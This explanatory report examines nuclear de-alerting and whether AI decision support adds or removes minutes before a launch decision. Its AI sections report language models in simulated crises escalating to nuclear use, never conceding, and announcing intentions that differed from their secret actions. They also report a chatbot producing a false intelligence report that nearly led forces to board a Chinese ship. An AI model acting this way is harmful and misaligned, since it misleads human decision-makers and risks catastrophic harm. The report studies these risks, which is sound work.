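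Critics of de-alerting also need to compare slower missiles with missiles that are always on alert. In the example, always-ready missiles would expose both countries to a harm of about 5 throughout the crisis, or perhaps a little less because nobody would have made an alarming move. Slower missiles would expose each country to a harm of only 1 if no race began. Even if a race always left a country behind, with a harm of 20, that country would be better off with slower missiles as long as the chance of a race was below about 21%. The example's numbers are invented, so this figure isn't a forecast. But the comparison shows that critics must argue both that falling behind would be disastrous and that a race is fairly likely.

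### How much retaliation is enough?

Hall, Capello and Lambert (1998), in *A Post-Cold War Nuclear Strategy Model*, criticized most proposals for major changes to nuclear forces for not showing how they would preserve deterrence and stability in a crisis. To answer this criticism, reformers would have to calculate how many warheads would survive if the other side returned its missiles to alert first.

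At least 720 American warheads are usually at sea, and a Russian attack on every silo would leave them untouched. That is reassuring only if the submarines carry everything they need to fire. Bailey and Barish pointed out that a submarine with its warheads or essential parts stored ashore would have to collect them from port or a supply ship, where an enemy could find it. Their objection is a good reason not to remove warheads or parts from submarines, but it doesn't apply to slowing missiles in silos.

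Russia has more to fear because the submarines that protect the United States also threaten Russian silos. Even with every American ICBM off alert, the submarines would carry far more than the 252 warheads needed to aim two at each of Russia's 126 silos. Pinning open the American safety switches would therefore only partly reassure Russia.

In a crisis, Russia would gain more from dispersing its mobile missiles and submarines than from making its silo-based missiles ready to fire, because dispersal would raise its surviving warheads from about 281 to about 1,275. Karas suggested disabling mobile missiles in a way that would still let crews drive them out and repair them in the field. American officials might mistake the dispersal for preparation to attack, but it would give Russia less reason to fire early.

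Experts disagree about whether a few hundred warheads are enough. Karas quotes Blair, who thought they were, and that Russia would gain no significant advantage by restoring its missiles first. Karas also quotes Keith Payne, an American nuclear strategist, who doubted that a small American force could cover the necessary targets in Russia, China and hostile regional powers. But Payne was considering everything the United States might want its weapons to do. In a re-alerting race, the warheads only have to convince a leader that striking first would bring terrible retaliation. Kristensen and McKinzie's estimate that 37 warheads could cause more than 115 million casualties strongly supports Blair on that narrower question.

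### Is the race a myth?

David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the “Re-Alerting Race”* (2016) that the United States has no good reason to put its ICBMs back on alert in a crisis, since its submarines already deter an attack. If the war plans no longer included launch on warning, nobody would need to do so, and there would be no race.

For the United States, this matches the version of the example in which many warheads survive, and Wright is correct that waiting is then the better choice. Russia might still restore its missiles alone, which would be worse than if both countries waited but would not be a race. Russia would have less reason to do so if it believed that the United States would wait, so letting Russia check the American switches would help. Wright's argument is weaker as a prediction, because a frightened president might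 restore the missiles even with nothing to gain.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* objects that relying on submarines puts all the risk into one option. If an enemy secretly learned to find them, the United States would unknowingly move from the safe version of the example to the dangerous one.

Others reply that a crisis is the worst time to have missiles on alert. Common Dreams (2015) makes this point when defending Generals Cartwright and Dvorkin's appeal to give up launch on warning. The argument assumes that nuclear use is more likely in a crisis, which RAND notes analysts generally accept.

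In the example, this reply implies a higher value for the harm when both countries restore their missiles. If that harm were 25 instead of 5, waiting would be the better choice even for a country that would lose most of its weapons by falling behind. The logic is sound, but leaders worried about an enemy attack may give too little weight to the danger of their own mistakes.

Kristensen, in *New Report*, calls the race argument a "straw man" that overplays the risks of de-alerting and downplays its benefits. That label is unfair, since American officials do make the argument. His study with McKinzie criticizes those officials better, arguing that alert levels rest on circular logic in which "forces are on alert because there are forces on alert".

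Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked at a research centre of the Russian General Staff, also thought that both countries could greatly reduce alert levels without making a crisis less stable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations*. But Blair, the best-known advocate of de-alerting, accepted that a "breakneck" race would severely undermine stability. He expected weapons already on alert, and inactive ones that an enemy could not destroy, to keep the situation stable. The race is therefore a real problem, but a much smaller one if the plan protects enough warheads.

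### Watching for restored missiles

Ford sees dangers both with and without verification. If each country can see the other's missiles, it will quickly notice when crews begin returning them to readiness, and that could start a race to do the same. If it cannot see them, it may suspect cheating and secretly keep some of its own missiles ready. In Ford's worst case, both countries cheat and each believes that the other has not. One attacks, expecting weak retaliation, and the other fires its hidden missiles.

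Some measures are much easier to check than others. Karas thought inspectors could check a sample of silos to confirm that the warheads were gone, and sensors on the silo doors could warn of large-scale work. Satellite pictures alone could not show whether rocks piled on a silo lid were real. Bailey and Barish added that crews might clear a blocked lid quickly with explosives.

Small-scale cheating might escape notice, but it would achieve little. Suppose Russian inspectors could open ten of the 400 American silos, chosen at random. They would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one restored missile if crews had secretly restored 100, but only about a 40% chance if crews had restored 20. Karas similarly argued that the number of inspections needed depends on how quickly cheating could produce a useful advantage.

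For the United States, even a fairly large violation would change little. Suppose Russia secretly restored 50 silo-based missiles carrying about 130 warheads. If it aimed two warheads at each American silo, and each warhead had the 80% chance of success assumed earlier, it could destroy about 62 missiles. The United States would still have about 1,058 of its 1,120 warheads in silos and at sea. Secretly restored American ICBMs would add little to the threat to Russian silos, because American submarines could already attack those silos. Russia would most want to check the submarines, which are the hardest weapons to monitor.

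Verification might also fail in a crisis. Bailey and Barish expected governments to start seeing foreign inspectors as enemy agents and restrict their access, which would make the crisis worse. Electronic seals would avoid some of this trouble, but a government could switch them off. The other side would then have to decide whether the missing signal was a fault or a warning, much as NORAD did when a sensor failed.

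In *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2005), Podvig proposed taking missiles off alert in secret, without inspectors. He argued that verification prevents de-alerting from being effective. If outsiders can't tell whether missiles are on alert, putting them back on alert sends no signal that could start a race to do the same. But a rival that can't see the missiles come off alert has no reason to feel safer.

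### Ford's trade-off

Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, thinks opponents of de-alerting worry most about a deliberate attack, which he calls a Type A risk, while supporters worry most about a mistaken or accidental launch, a Type B risk. Measures that reduce one risk can increase the other.

Supporters and opponents of de-alerting both say they want to give leaders more time, but they mean different periods. Supporters want leaders to have more than the few minutes between a warning and the predicted impact. Opponents want leaders to be able to wait longer in a crisis before taking a step that looks like preparation for war. In a short summary of his paper, *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* (2010), Ford described these as different "time horizons".

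Ford proposed keeping the ability to launch on warning while giving leaders less reason to use it. His most useful suggestion was to make the command system more likely to survive an attack. According to Blair, whom Ford cites, the United States in the early 1970s expected at least twice as many weapons to survive a Soviet attack as it could have controlled afterward. Ford thought smaller arsenals might make it possible to protect the command system. The American war plan had reportedly listed about 16,000 Soviet targets in 1985 and 2,500 a decade later. Protecting the system looks harder now that New START has expired and the United States and Russia can add warheads.

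A command system that could survive an attack would also make slower missiles safer. In the example, it would reduce the harm of falling behind, because the country could use more of its surviving warheads. Ford offered such a system as an alternative to de-alerting, but a government could do both. Karas noted that countries confident in their command systems should find de-alerting easier to accept.

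Ford also favoured missile defence, since a leader who could shoot down a few missiles would have less need to respond to a warning of a small attack. Such a defence might have helped with the Norwegian rocket of 1995, but not with the 1,400 missiles on NORAD's screens in 1979. American defences could also make Russia more anxious, because they might intercept the few hundred Russian warheads that survived a surprise attack. Ford accepted that a nearly complete defence could tempt its owner to strike first, but Russia might start worrying well before American defences were that good.

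He also wanted the two countries to share warning data. They had agreed in 1997 to build two joint satellites, but the Pentagon stopped asking for money for the project in 2004. In 2000 they agreed to open a joint data centre, which was still not running when Ford wrote ten years later. Shared data could clear up some false alarms, especially those caused by scientific rockets. But Karas reported a concern that Russian officials might suspect tampering, because American staff would process the data before sending it. That suspicion would be strongest in a crisis. Podvig also thought that efforts to repair Russia's warning system probably increased the risk of an accidental launch, perhaps because leaders would be more willing to act on a system they trusted.

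Some people have proposed fitting missiles with radio-controlled explosives so that a government could destroy them after a mistaken launch. Ford noted that an enemy might try to take over the system. The target country might also fire back before learning that the missiles had been destroyed.

### Three nuclear powers

In 1998, Karas thought de-alerting mattered little for China, which had only a few ICBMs and no known ability to launch on warning. China has since built a warning system and probably loaded missiles into more than 100 silos, so that judgement no longer holds. Karas also doubted that Russia would leave its missiles off alert during a territorial confrontation with China, and he may still be right about that.

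A third country makes a race more likely if few weapons would survive an attack. Suppose a country thinks each of its two rivals has a 4% chance of restoring its missiles. That is below the 6% threshold in the example, so the country would wait if it faced only one rival. With two rivals, the chance that at least one restores its missiles is about 8% if they decide independently, so restoring becomes the better choice. In practice the decisions would be linked. If Russia restored its missiles because of a crisis with China, American officials might fear that Russia was preparing to attack the United States.

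An agreement would also be harder to design. Karas wanted two countries to need about the same time to restore their missiles, and now three countries would have to match. If China stayed out, the United States and Russia would have slow missiles while China could still launch its own quickly. As Karas expected in 1998, China might refuse to reveal which of its missiles were on alert because that could help an enemy attack them.

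The United States has the least to lose by slowing its ICBMs first. It could do so without waiting for Russia and China to agree, because neither could destroy U.S. submarines at sea by making its silo-based missiles ready to launch again.

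## Does AI decision support add minutes or take them away?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could help officers recognise false alarms sooner, so that fewer would still be unresolved when a leader had to decide. It can do much less to speed up confirmation of a real attack, because software cannot bring missiles within radar range any sooner. The benefit disappears if commanders or rival states start to expect faster decisions, or if people believe software that mistakes a false alarm for an attack. There is no public evidence from a working nuclear warning centre, only from experiments on similar tasks, simulated crises and one serious mistake about a ship.

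### From the sensors to the commander

American early warning is already partly automatic. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes systems that help detect and track possible launches but leave people to judge what the tracks mean. Developers want to add machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by engineers. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile.

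The Pentagon announced a broader plan in September 2026. Its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, gave companies until 24 September to propose software that would combine scattered data on space and missile threats. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, DIU's call for proposals, states that existing tools struggle to tell apart objects that are close together. DIU wants software that merges radar data, satellite images, video and classified intelligence reports, and displays new data within five seconds of its arrival, ideally two. Alerts must come with a confidence score, and users must be able to trace the data behind them.

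*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the plan as a way to reduce confusion in missile defence, where seconds matter. The notice from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) does not mention nuclear launch decisions. But DIU wants the software to serve analysts who check each alert, people who only supervise, and fully automated workflows, so its output could reach many parts of the command system.

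As far as the public can tell, other uses are still proposals. Agahi describes software that would compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, and software that would look for unusual readings from a faulty sensor.

Chatbots are already common in the Pentagon's other work, and they could summarise a warning or draft options. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the department had added two more to its general portal in August. Tucker (2026) describes a more ambitious tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. It uses software agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

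Futurism quotes an expert who told Politico that she had heard commanders ask for similar help in a crisis, from something that could draw on the results of war games. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control.

The table lists these uses with the delay that each could shorten.

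| Use of AI | Public status | Delay it could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Resolving a false alarm |
| Combining sensor data | Pentagon sought proposals in September 2026 | Evaluating a warning |
| Matching a launch to earlier ones | Proposed | Resolving a false alarm |
| Spotting faulty sensors | Proposed | Resolving a false alarm |
| Summarising for commanders | Chatbots available for general Pentagon work | Briefing the president |
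| Drafting options | Tools exist for conventional targeting; some commanders want them in a crisis | Briefing the president |

### How much of the wait is computing?

Marsh's 1985 timings give a rough upper limit on the time faster computing could save. If the fuller satellite report, the computers' evaluation and NORAD's assessment were all instant, they would save two and a half minutes. In an attack from a nearby submarine, the president would then have four and a half minutes instead of two in the best case, and still no time in the worst.

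Even that is too generous, because radar confirmation would not come any sooner. If confirmation came 15 minutes before impact, an instant assessment by NORAD would give the president about eight minutes to act on a confirmed warning instead of seven and a half. The other two minutes saved would come before confirmation, and staff could use them to wake and brief the president.

Officials could save another three to seven minutes by trusting software to judge the satellite data instead of waiting for radar. The extra time would not be worth losing this second sensor, which makes a mistaken launch much less likely.

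Better briefings look more promising than faster computing. If a briefing takes five minutes, which is a guess, a clear summary that halved it would save as much time as making all of Marsh's computing steps instant. Agahi argues that AI could give officials a clearer understanding of a threat by combining information from several sources.

AI could probably help most by exposing false alarms, though the four best-known ones suggest that results would vary:

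- Software could have matched the Norwegian rocket of 1995 to Norway's advance notice in seconds, but only if somebody had entered the notice.
- Software that looks for unusual readings would very likely have caught the illogical missile counts of June 1980.
- Software trained to recognise attacks might well have been fooled by the simulated data of November 1979, unless it also checked whether the sensors had detected anything.
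- In 1983 the Soviet warning software itself reportedly made the mistake.

### When faster checking helps

In the earlier example, with 100 alarms a year, an average of two minutes to resolve each one and five minutes before a decision, about 0.67 alarms would remain unresolved at the deadline over a 30-day crisis. If AI halved the average checking time, the number would fall to 0.06.

If leaders came to expect an answer in two and a half minutes instead of five, the number would return to 0.67, cancelling the benefit of faster checking.

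Faster checking also helps less if the software sometimes confirms a false alarm as a real attack and people believe it. The table adds these wrongly confirmed alarms to the unresolved ones, again assuming 100 alarms a year.

| Case | Minutes available | Average minutes to resolve | False alarms wrongly confirmed | Dangerous alarms in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2 | None | 0.67 |
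| Faster checks | 5 | 1 | None | 0.06 |
| Faster checks, earlier decision | 2.5 | 1 | None | 0.67 |
| Faster checks, few errors | 5 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.14 |
| Faster checks, many errors | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.87 |
| Slightly earlier decision, some errors | 4 | 1 | 3 in 100 | 0.39 |

The benefit is gone once people accept a wrong confirmation for about one false alarm in 13. The real limit is probably lower, because a wrongly confirmed alarm is more dangerous than an unresolved one. A president who hears that the system has confirmed an attack no longer has the officers' uncertainty as a reason to wait.

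The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out officers' mistakes that AI might correct. But the example shows that a short average checking time is not enough to make a warning system safer. Buyers also need to know how often the software is wrong and whether the people using it would notice.

### Who uses the saved minutes?

AI does not change how long a missile takes to arrive, so in principle a leader could use every minute it saves to decide what to do. Experience in conventional war suggests that armed forces often use saved time to act sooner instead.

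*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, an American program that combines data and helps identify targets. With it, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly brought senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. The United States used the time saved to attack thousands of targets quickly. Acting quickly makes sense when a target may move, but a president facing a missile warning gains nothing by launching before the last safe moment.

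Presidents might still hurry, as many officials did in the Munich simulation. A polished summary with a confidence score and a list of options could make an early decision feel even more justified, because it would seem to leave nothing to find out. Staff could counter this by showing the president how many minutes remained and which checks were unfinished.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI in their command structures, which shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it. A government that expects its rival to act in minutes may prepare its own forces to act sooner.

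AI could also make a rival fear for its missiles. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns about "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyberattack or bombing to stop missiles before they take off. The article reports that the United States is adding AI to systems that predict launches and identify targets it could attack to prevent them. Russia would have more reason to launch on warning if it thought AI could find its hidden missiles.

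Russia could easily overestimate the threat from American AI. In the earlier estimate, about 1,275 Russian warheads would survive an attack if Russia had several days to disperse its forces. If AI helped the United States destroy half of the dispersed mobile missiles, about 1,000 warheads would still survive, most of them on submarines. But Russian planners could not know how well the American software worked and would probably assume the worst.

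### Five minutes to check an answer

DIU wants its software to show its reasoning and give a confidence score. Both would help an analyst with an hour to spare, but the score could badly mislead a president who has only a few minutes to decide.

Suppose the software reports 95% confidence that an attack is real, but its developers tested it on equal numbers of simulated attacks and false alarms. The score then means the evidence is 19 times more likely to appear in an attack than in a false alarm. In the peacetime example used earlier, where about one serious alarm in 2,000 was real, the chance of an attack would be just under 1%. In the crisis example, it would be about 54%. Somebody would have to explain this difference to the president, and "95%" is much easier to say and remember than the explanation.

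Combining data can also weaken the safeguard of requiring two independent sensors. If one program interprets the data from both sensors, a mistake in the program can make them appear to agree. Officers could still check the result against the raw sensor data, as they did in June 1980, if they had a separate feed and time to look at it.

Real attacks are also too rare to train or test on. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that data about war are scarce and that enemy deception can skew them. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A system could perform very well through years of calm and then face new conditions in a crisis, with both sides dispersing missiles and jamming each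 other's sensors.

To be 95% sure that software is wrong less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 cases in a row without a mistake. At the rates NORAD reported for 1977 to 1983, it would take just over two years to collect 300 lower-level alarms, but 350 years to collect 300 alarms serious enough for a Threat Assessment Conference.

Testers can use simulated attacks instead, and DIU will favour companies that can generate artificial data. These tests are worth doing, though they cover only the attacks and faults that somebody thought to simulate.

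The objection is weaker for the simpler task of recognising a launch, because countries test missiles and send rockets into space often enough to provide plenty of real examples. Agahi accepts that AI may be good at detecting launches but doubts that it could interpret the political and military context well enough to decide whether one was a threat. The case for using AI to filter out bad tracks is therefore stronger than the case for using it to judge an enemy's intentions.

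In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) sees possible benefits in planning operations and predicting when equipment will need maintenance, but considers some of the risks to be inherent in machine learning. Maintenance is a sensible first use for AI, because engineers can check a prediction before anyone has to rely on it.

### Do trained people follow bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues tested for it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all 25 or under and had some university education.

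Each participant used the shape of the wings and tails to judge whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds per aircraft. After most answers, they received advice they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

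The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases, compared with 11.6% for the public. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but the cadets' rate is still a little over half of the public's. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) as when it was not (4.6%), while this made little difference to the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group.

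Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets trust software more appropriately than the public does, perhaps because of their training. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52%, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

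The public sample came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). That survey found that a little knowledge of AI can produce too much confidence, so automation bias did not simply fall as people learned more. A short course for presidential advisers might therefore do harm if it taught them what AI can do but not how it fails.

Accurate software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more errors of this kind when their software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users of a warning system that had been right for ten years would have had very little practice at spotting its errors.

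In the table's example, suppose the software wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 20. If officers caught four out of five of these errors, one false alarm in 100 would get through, and a crisis would produce about 0.14 dangerous alarms. If years of good performance by the software had made officers less careful and they caught only half of the errors, the number of dangerous alarms would nearly double to 0.26.

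Chatbots may encourage the same habit. Defense One (2026) reports Wharton business school research in which people using chatbots spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on an answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

People can also trust software too little. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. So telling officers to doubt their software is not enough. They need to know when it is reliable, and nobody can learn from experience whether it would be reliable in a nuclear attack.

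### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders used a chatbot to draft options, they would need to know how it behaved in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

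Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale where 125 meant nuclear threats or alerts, 450 meant the use of short-range nuclear weapons, and 1,000 meant full nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

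Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2's median peak score rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude's median peak score was about 850 in both conditions. No model chose even the smallest concession in any game.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because Payne had programmed random accidents that occasionally made an action more extreme than the one the model chose. Both times, GPT-5.2 had already chosen severe nuclear escalation, so a small increase was enough to reach all-out war.

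These results don't show that a deadline makes AI more likely to treat a false alarm as real. The models did not have to judge a missile warning, and Payne's deadlines were numbers of turns, after which the losing side would be defeated. He also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the others, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. There were only 21 games, so the percentages for each model depend on a handful of results.

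The study does give good reason not to rely on a model's good behavior in an exercise without time pressure. GPT-5.2 looked passive in the games without a deadline, and opponents that predicted it would stay passive lost to it. Earlier work by Payne and a colleague had found OpenAI's models highly cooperative in a simpler game, which would have been an equally poor guide to how GPT-5.2 would behave.

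Models that expressed doubts in writing did not always act cautiously either. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. DIU's requirement for visible reasoning would let an officer read such a warning, but the model's recommendation might still not reflect it.

Payne also cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation. Human participants were also willing to escalate in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, where about two-thirds launched. An AI adviser that encouraged escalation would be most dangerous when advising a leader already inclined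 to escalate.

### Blind spots and too much information

In October 2026, Herbert Lin and the psychologist Paul Slovic, who studied how lists of strike options affect people's choices, published *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They warn that current AI systems can amplify weaknesses in human thinking, speed up escalation between rivals, and overwhelm leaders with information.

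The experiments on strike options support the first of these. Software that drafts options would determine which ones go on the list, and it could make the problem worse by generating a wide range of strike options in seconds. But its designers could also make it always include the option not to launch, which a hurried officer might forget to list.

AI could plausibly speed up escalation, though there is less direct evidence for this. In the spiral of precautions that Phillips described, people would need hours or days to notice and report the other side's moves. Software that constantly monitored the other side might report those moves in minutes, before either government had time to explain what it was doing.

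AI could worsen or relieve information overload, depending on what reaches the leader. DIU expects its software to handle 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute in normal conditions and bursts of up to five gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. No staff could read that much, so something has to filter it. A good filter would save minutes, but a president would have no time to check what it had left out.

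AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is compatible with this argument, although it sounds like a rebuttal. Slovic and Lin worry about what people will do with the help of AI, not about a machine that launches missiles by itself.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had written with AI. CNN revealed this on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The incident involved no missile warning or decision about nuclear weapons.

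The analyst worked for Special Operations Command. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's account, reports that the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

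Commanders probably trusted the report largely because of its format. They are used to relying on reports that look like this, and this one gave them no obvious reason to ask how the analyst had identified the cargo. A confident summary of a missile warning could hide a weak source in the same way.

Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, according to the CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the military called off the operation.

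The story relies on four anonymous sources. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. One source said the report "almost started a war". That is possible, but boarding the ship would have been only the first step, and both governments would have had chances to stop before a war, let alone a nuclear one.

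No public account gives the time between the report and the planned boarding, but it was probably hours at least, since forces had time to receive the report, plan an operation and put aircraft in the air. Officials caught the error because they could still postpone the boarding while they traced the claim to its source. A president with seven minutes to decide could not trace a warning to its source and still launch before impact.

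But the extra time did not make anyone check early. Several people handled the report before somebody questioned it, just before the operation was due to begin. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that the mistake happened under direct human supervision. A person chose to use the chatbot, accepted its answer and sent out the report, and other people prepared to act on it.

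## Does a rule that a human must decide solve the problem?

A rule that a person must order every nuclear launch solves only part of the problem. It stops a computer from starting a war by itself, but it doesn't give the person more minutes or a way to check the warning. If a computer reports an attack with high confidence and the president has three minutes to decide, the president could obey the rule and still launch because of a false alarm.

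### A machine that retaliates

The rule excludes proposals to let a machine retaliate on the grounds that people are too slow. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States might need an AI system that could order a nuclear response by itself. They expected hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles to leave leaders less time than ballistic missiles do, and quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. An enemy who believed American leaders could not respond in time might risk a first strike.

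Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the launch.

Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to this than their title suggests. They also considered building forces that could absorb a first strike, attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, and placing missiles close to rivals to push them into arms control. Their main concern was not which of these the country chose. They also accepted that AI often fails and that nobody can train it on repeated nuclear wars. O'Brien rejected the idea a month later in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), but Lowther and McGiffin returned to it in *War on the Rocks* in March 2024.

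The timings given earlier weaken their argument. A machine that decided instantly would save only the minutes a president would have spent deciding. In the worst submarine attack in the earlier table, the launch process took five minutes too long even with no time allowed for a decision. To save the silo-based missiles, the machine would also have to skip radar confirmation, which would leave two minutes to spare but remove the best protection against a false alarm. Even that would be too slow against a missile that arrived in six minutes, because sending the order and getting the Minutemen to safety takes about seven.

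Automation could still ensure that submarines retaliated if an attack killed the president. But the submarines could wait until after the attack, and the delayed order that Winnefeld proposed would achieve much the same thing while leaving the decision to the president. Riding out an attack does mean accepting the deaths of many Americans, as Lowther and McGiffin objected, but launching early would not stop the warheads already on their way.

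### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the closest thing to such a machine, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once somebody had activated the system, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If it didn't, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

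Soviet leaders meant to activate Perimeter only if they feared losing control of their forces, according to Lowther and McGiffin. They cite a book by the journalist David Hoffman that describes the system as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. Accounts differ on how much choice anyone had after the order, but Podvig found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever operated Perimeter without a human decision.

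Its current condition is uncertain. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's land-based missile forces, said it had been improved and was working, while Schwartz and Horowitz write only that it may still be active in some form.

On these accounts, Perimeter was safer than the American proposal in one important way. It required nuclear explosions, so a faulty satellite or radar alone could not have triggered it. It could also have eased the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders who trusted it could wait and still expect retaliation if they died. The remaining danger was that an accidental or terrorist explosion would coincide with a communications failure, leaving an official in a bunker to decide with very little information.

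Perimeter would also satisfy a rule that only required a human to decide, since the official in the bunker is human. The American proposal is harder to classify, because its supporters could argue that the president made the decision months earlier by approving the list of responses. A useful rule would have to require a human to decide about the particular attack after the warning arrives.

### Automation as a threat

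A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten other countries, as Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argued in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026). A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. A computer has no fear of retaliation, so an automated threat may be more convincing.

They based the article on three survey experiments they had published in January in *Delegating Destruction*. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch the strike automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

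The first two experiments used members of the British public, and each person read one version. In the third, 117 members of Parliament read both versions in random order. The results were mixed.

| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
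| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No, about 39% in both versions | Yes, support for defying Putin fell by about 9 points |

The second experiment left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz expected the weaker wording to make an effect harder to find.

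The members of Parliament matter more because they are closer to real decisions, but their answers are puzzling. Automation made them more willing to back down, even though it didn't make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse to back down. In their August article, they report only that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, which oversimplifies the politicians' answers.

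The scenario also made the threat easy to believe by saying that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing. The experiments therefore show only that automation could help a country make threats.

But the system in the scenario launches on warning and nobody can stop it, so if it worked as described, a false alarm would cause a nuclear strike. Members of the public in the first experiment rated an accidental launch about 13 percentage points more likely under automation. Fear of an accidental launch might make a threat more effective, which would give a reckless government a reason to make its system less safe. That possibility is a good reason to ban such systems, whatever one thinks about decision time.

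### What governments have promised

The American commitments cover the launch decision better than the warning that leads to it. The broadest is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where the Biden administration promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" would include early warning. But a later president can drop this policy without asking Congress.

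In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree on limits for AI that warns of attacks or advises leaders, or on a way to verify compliance.

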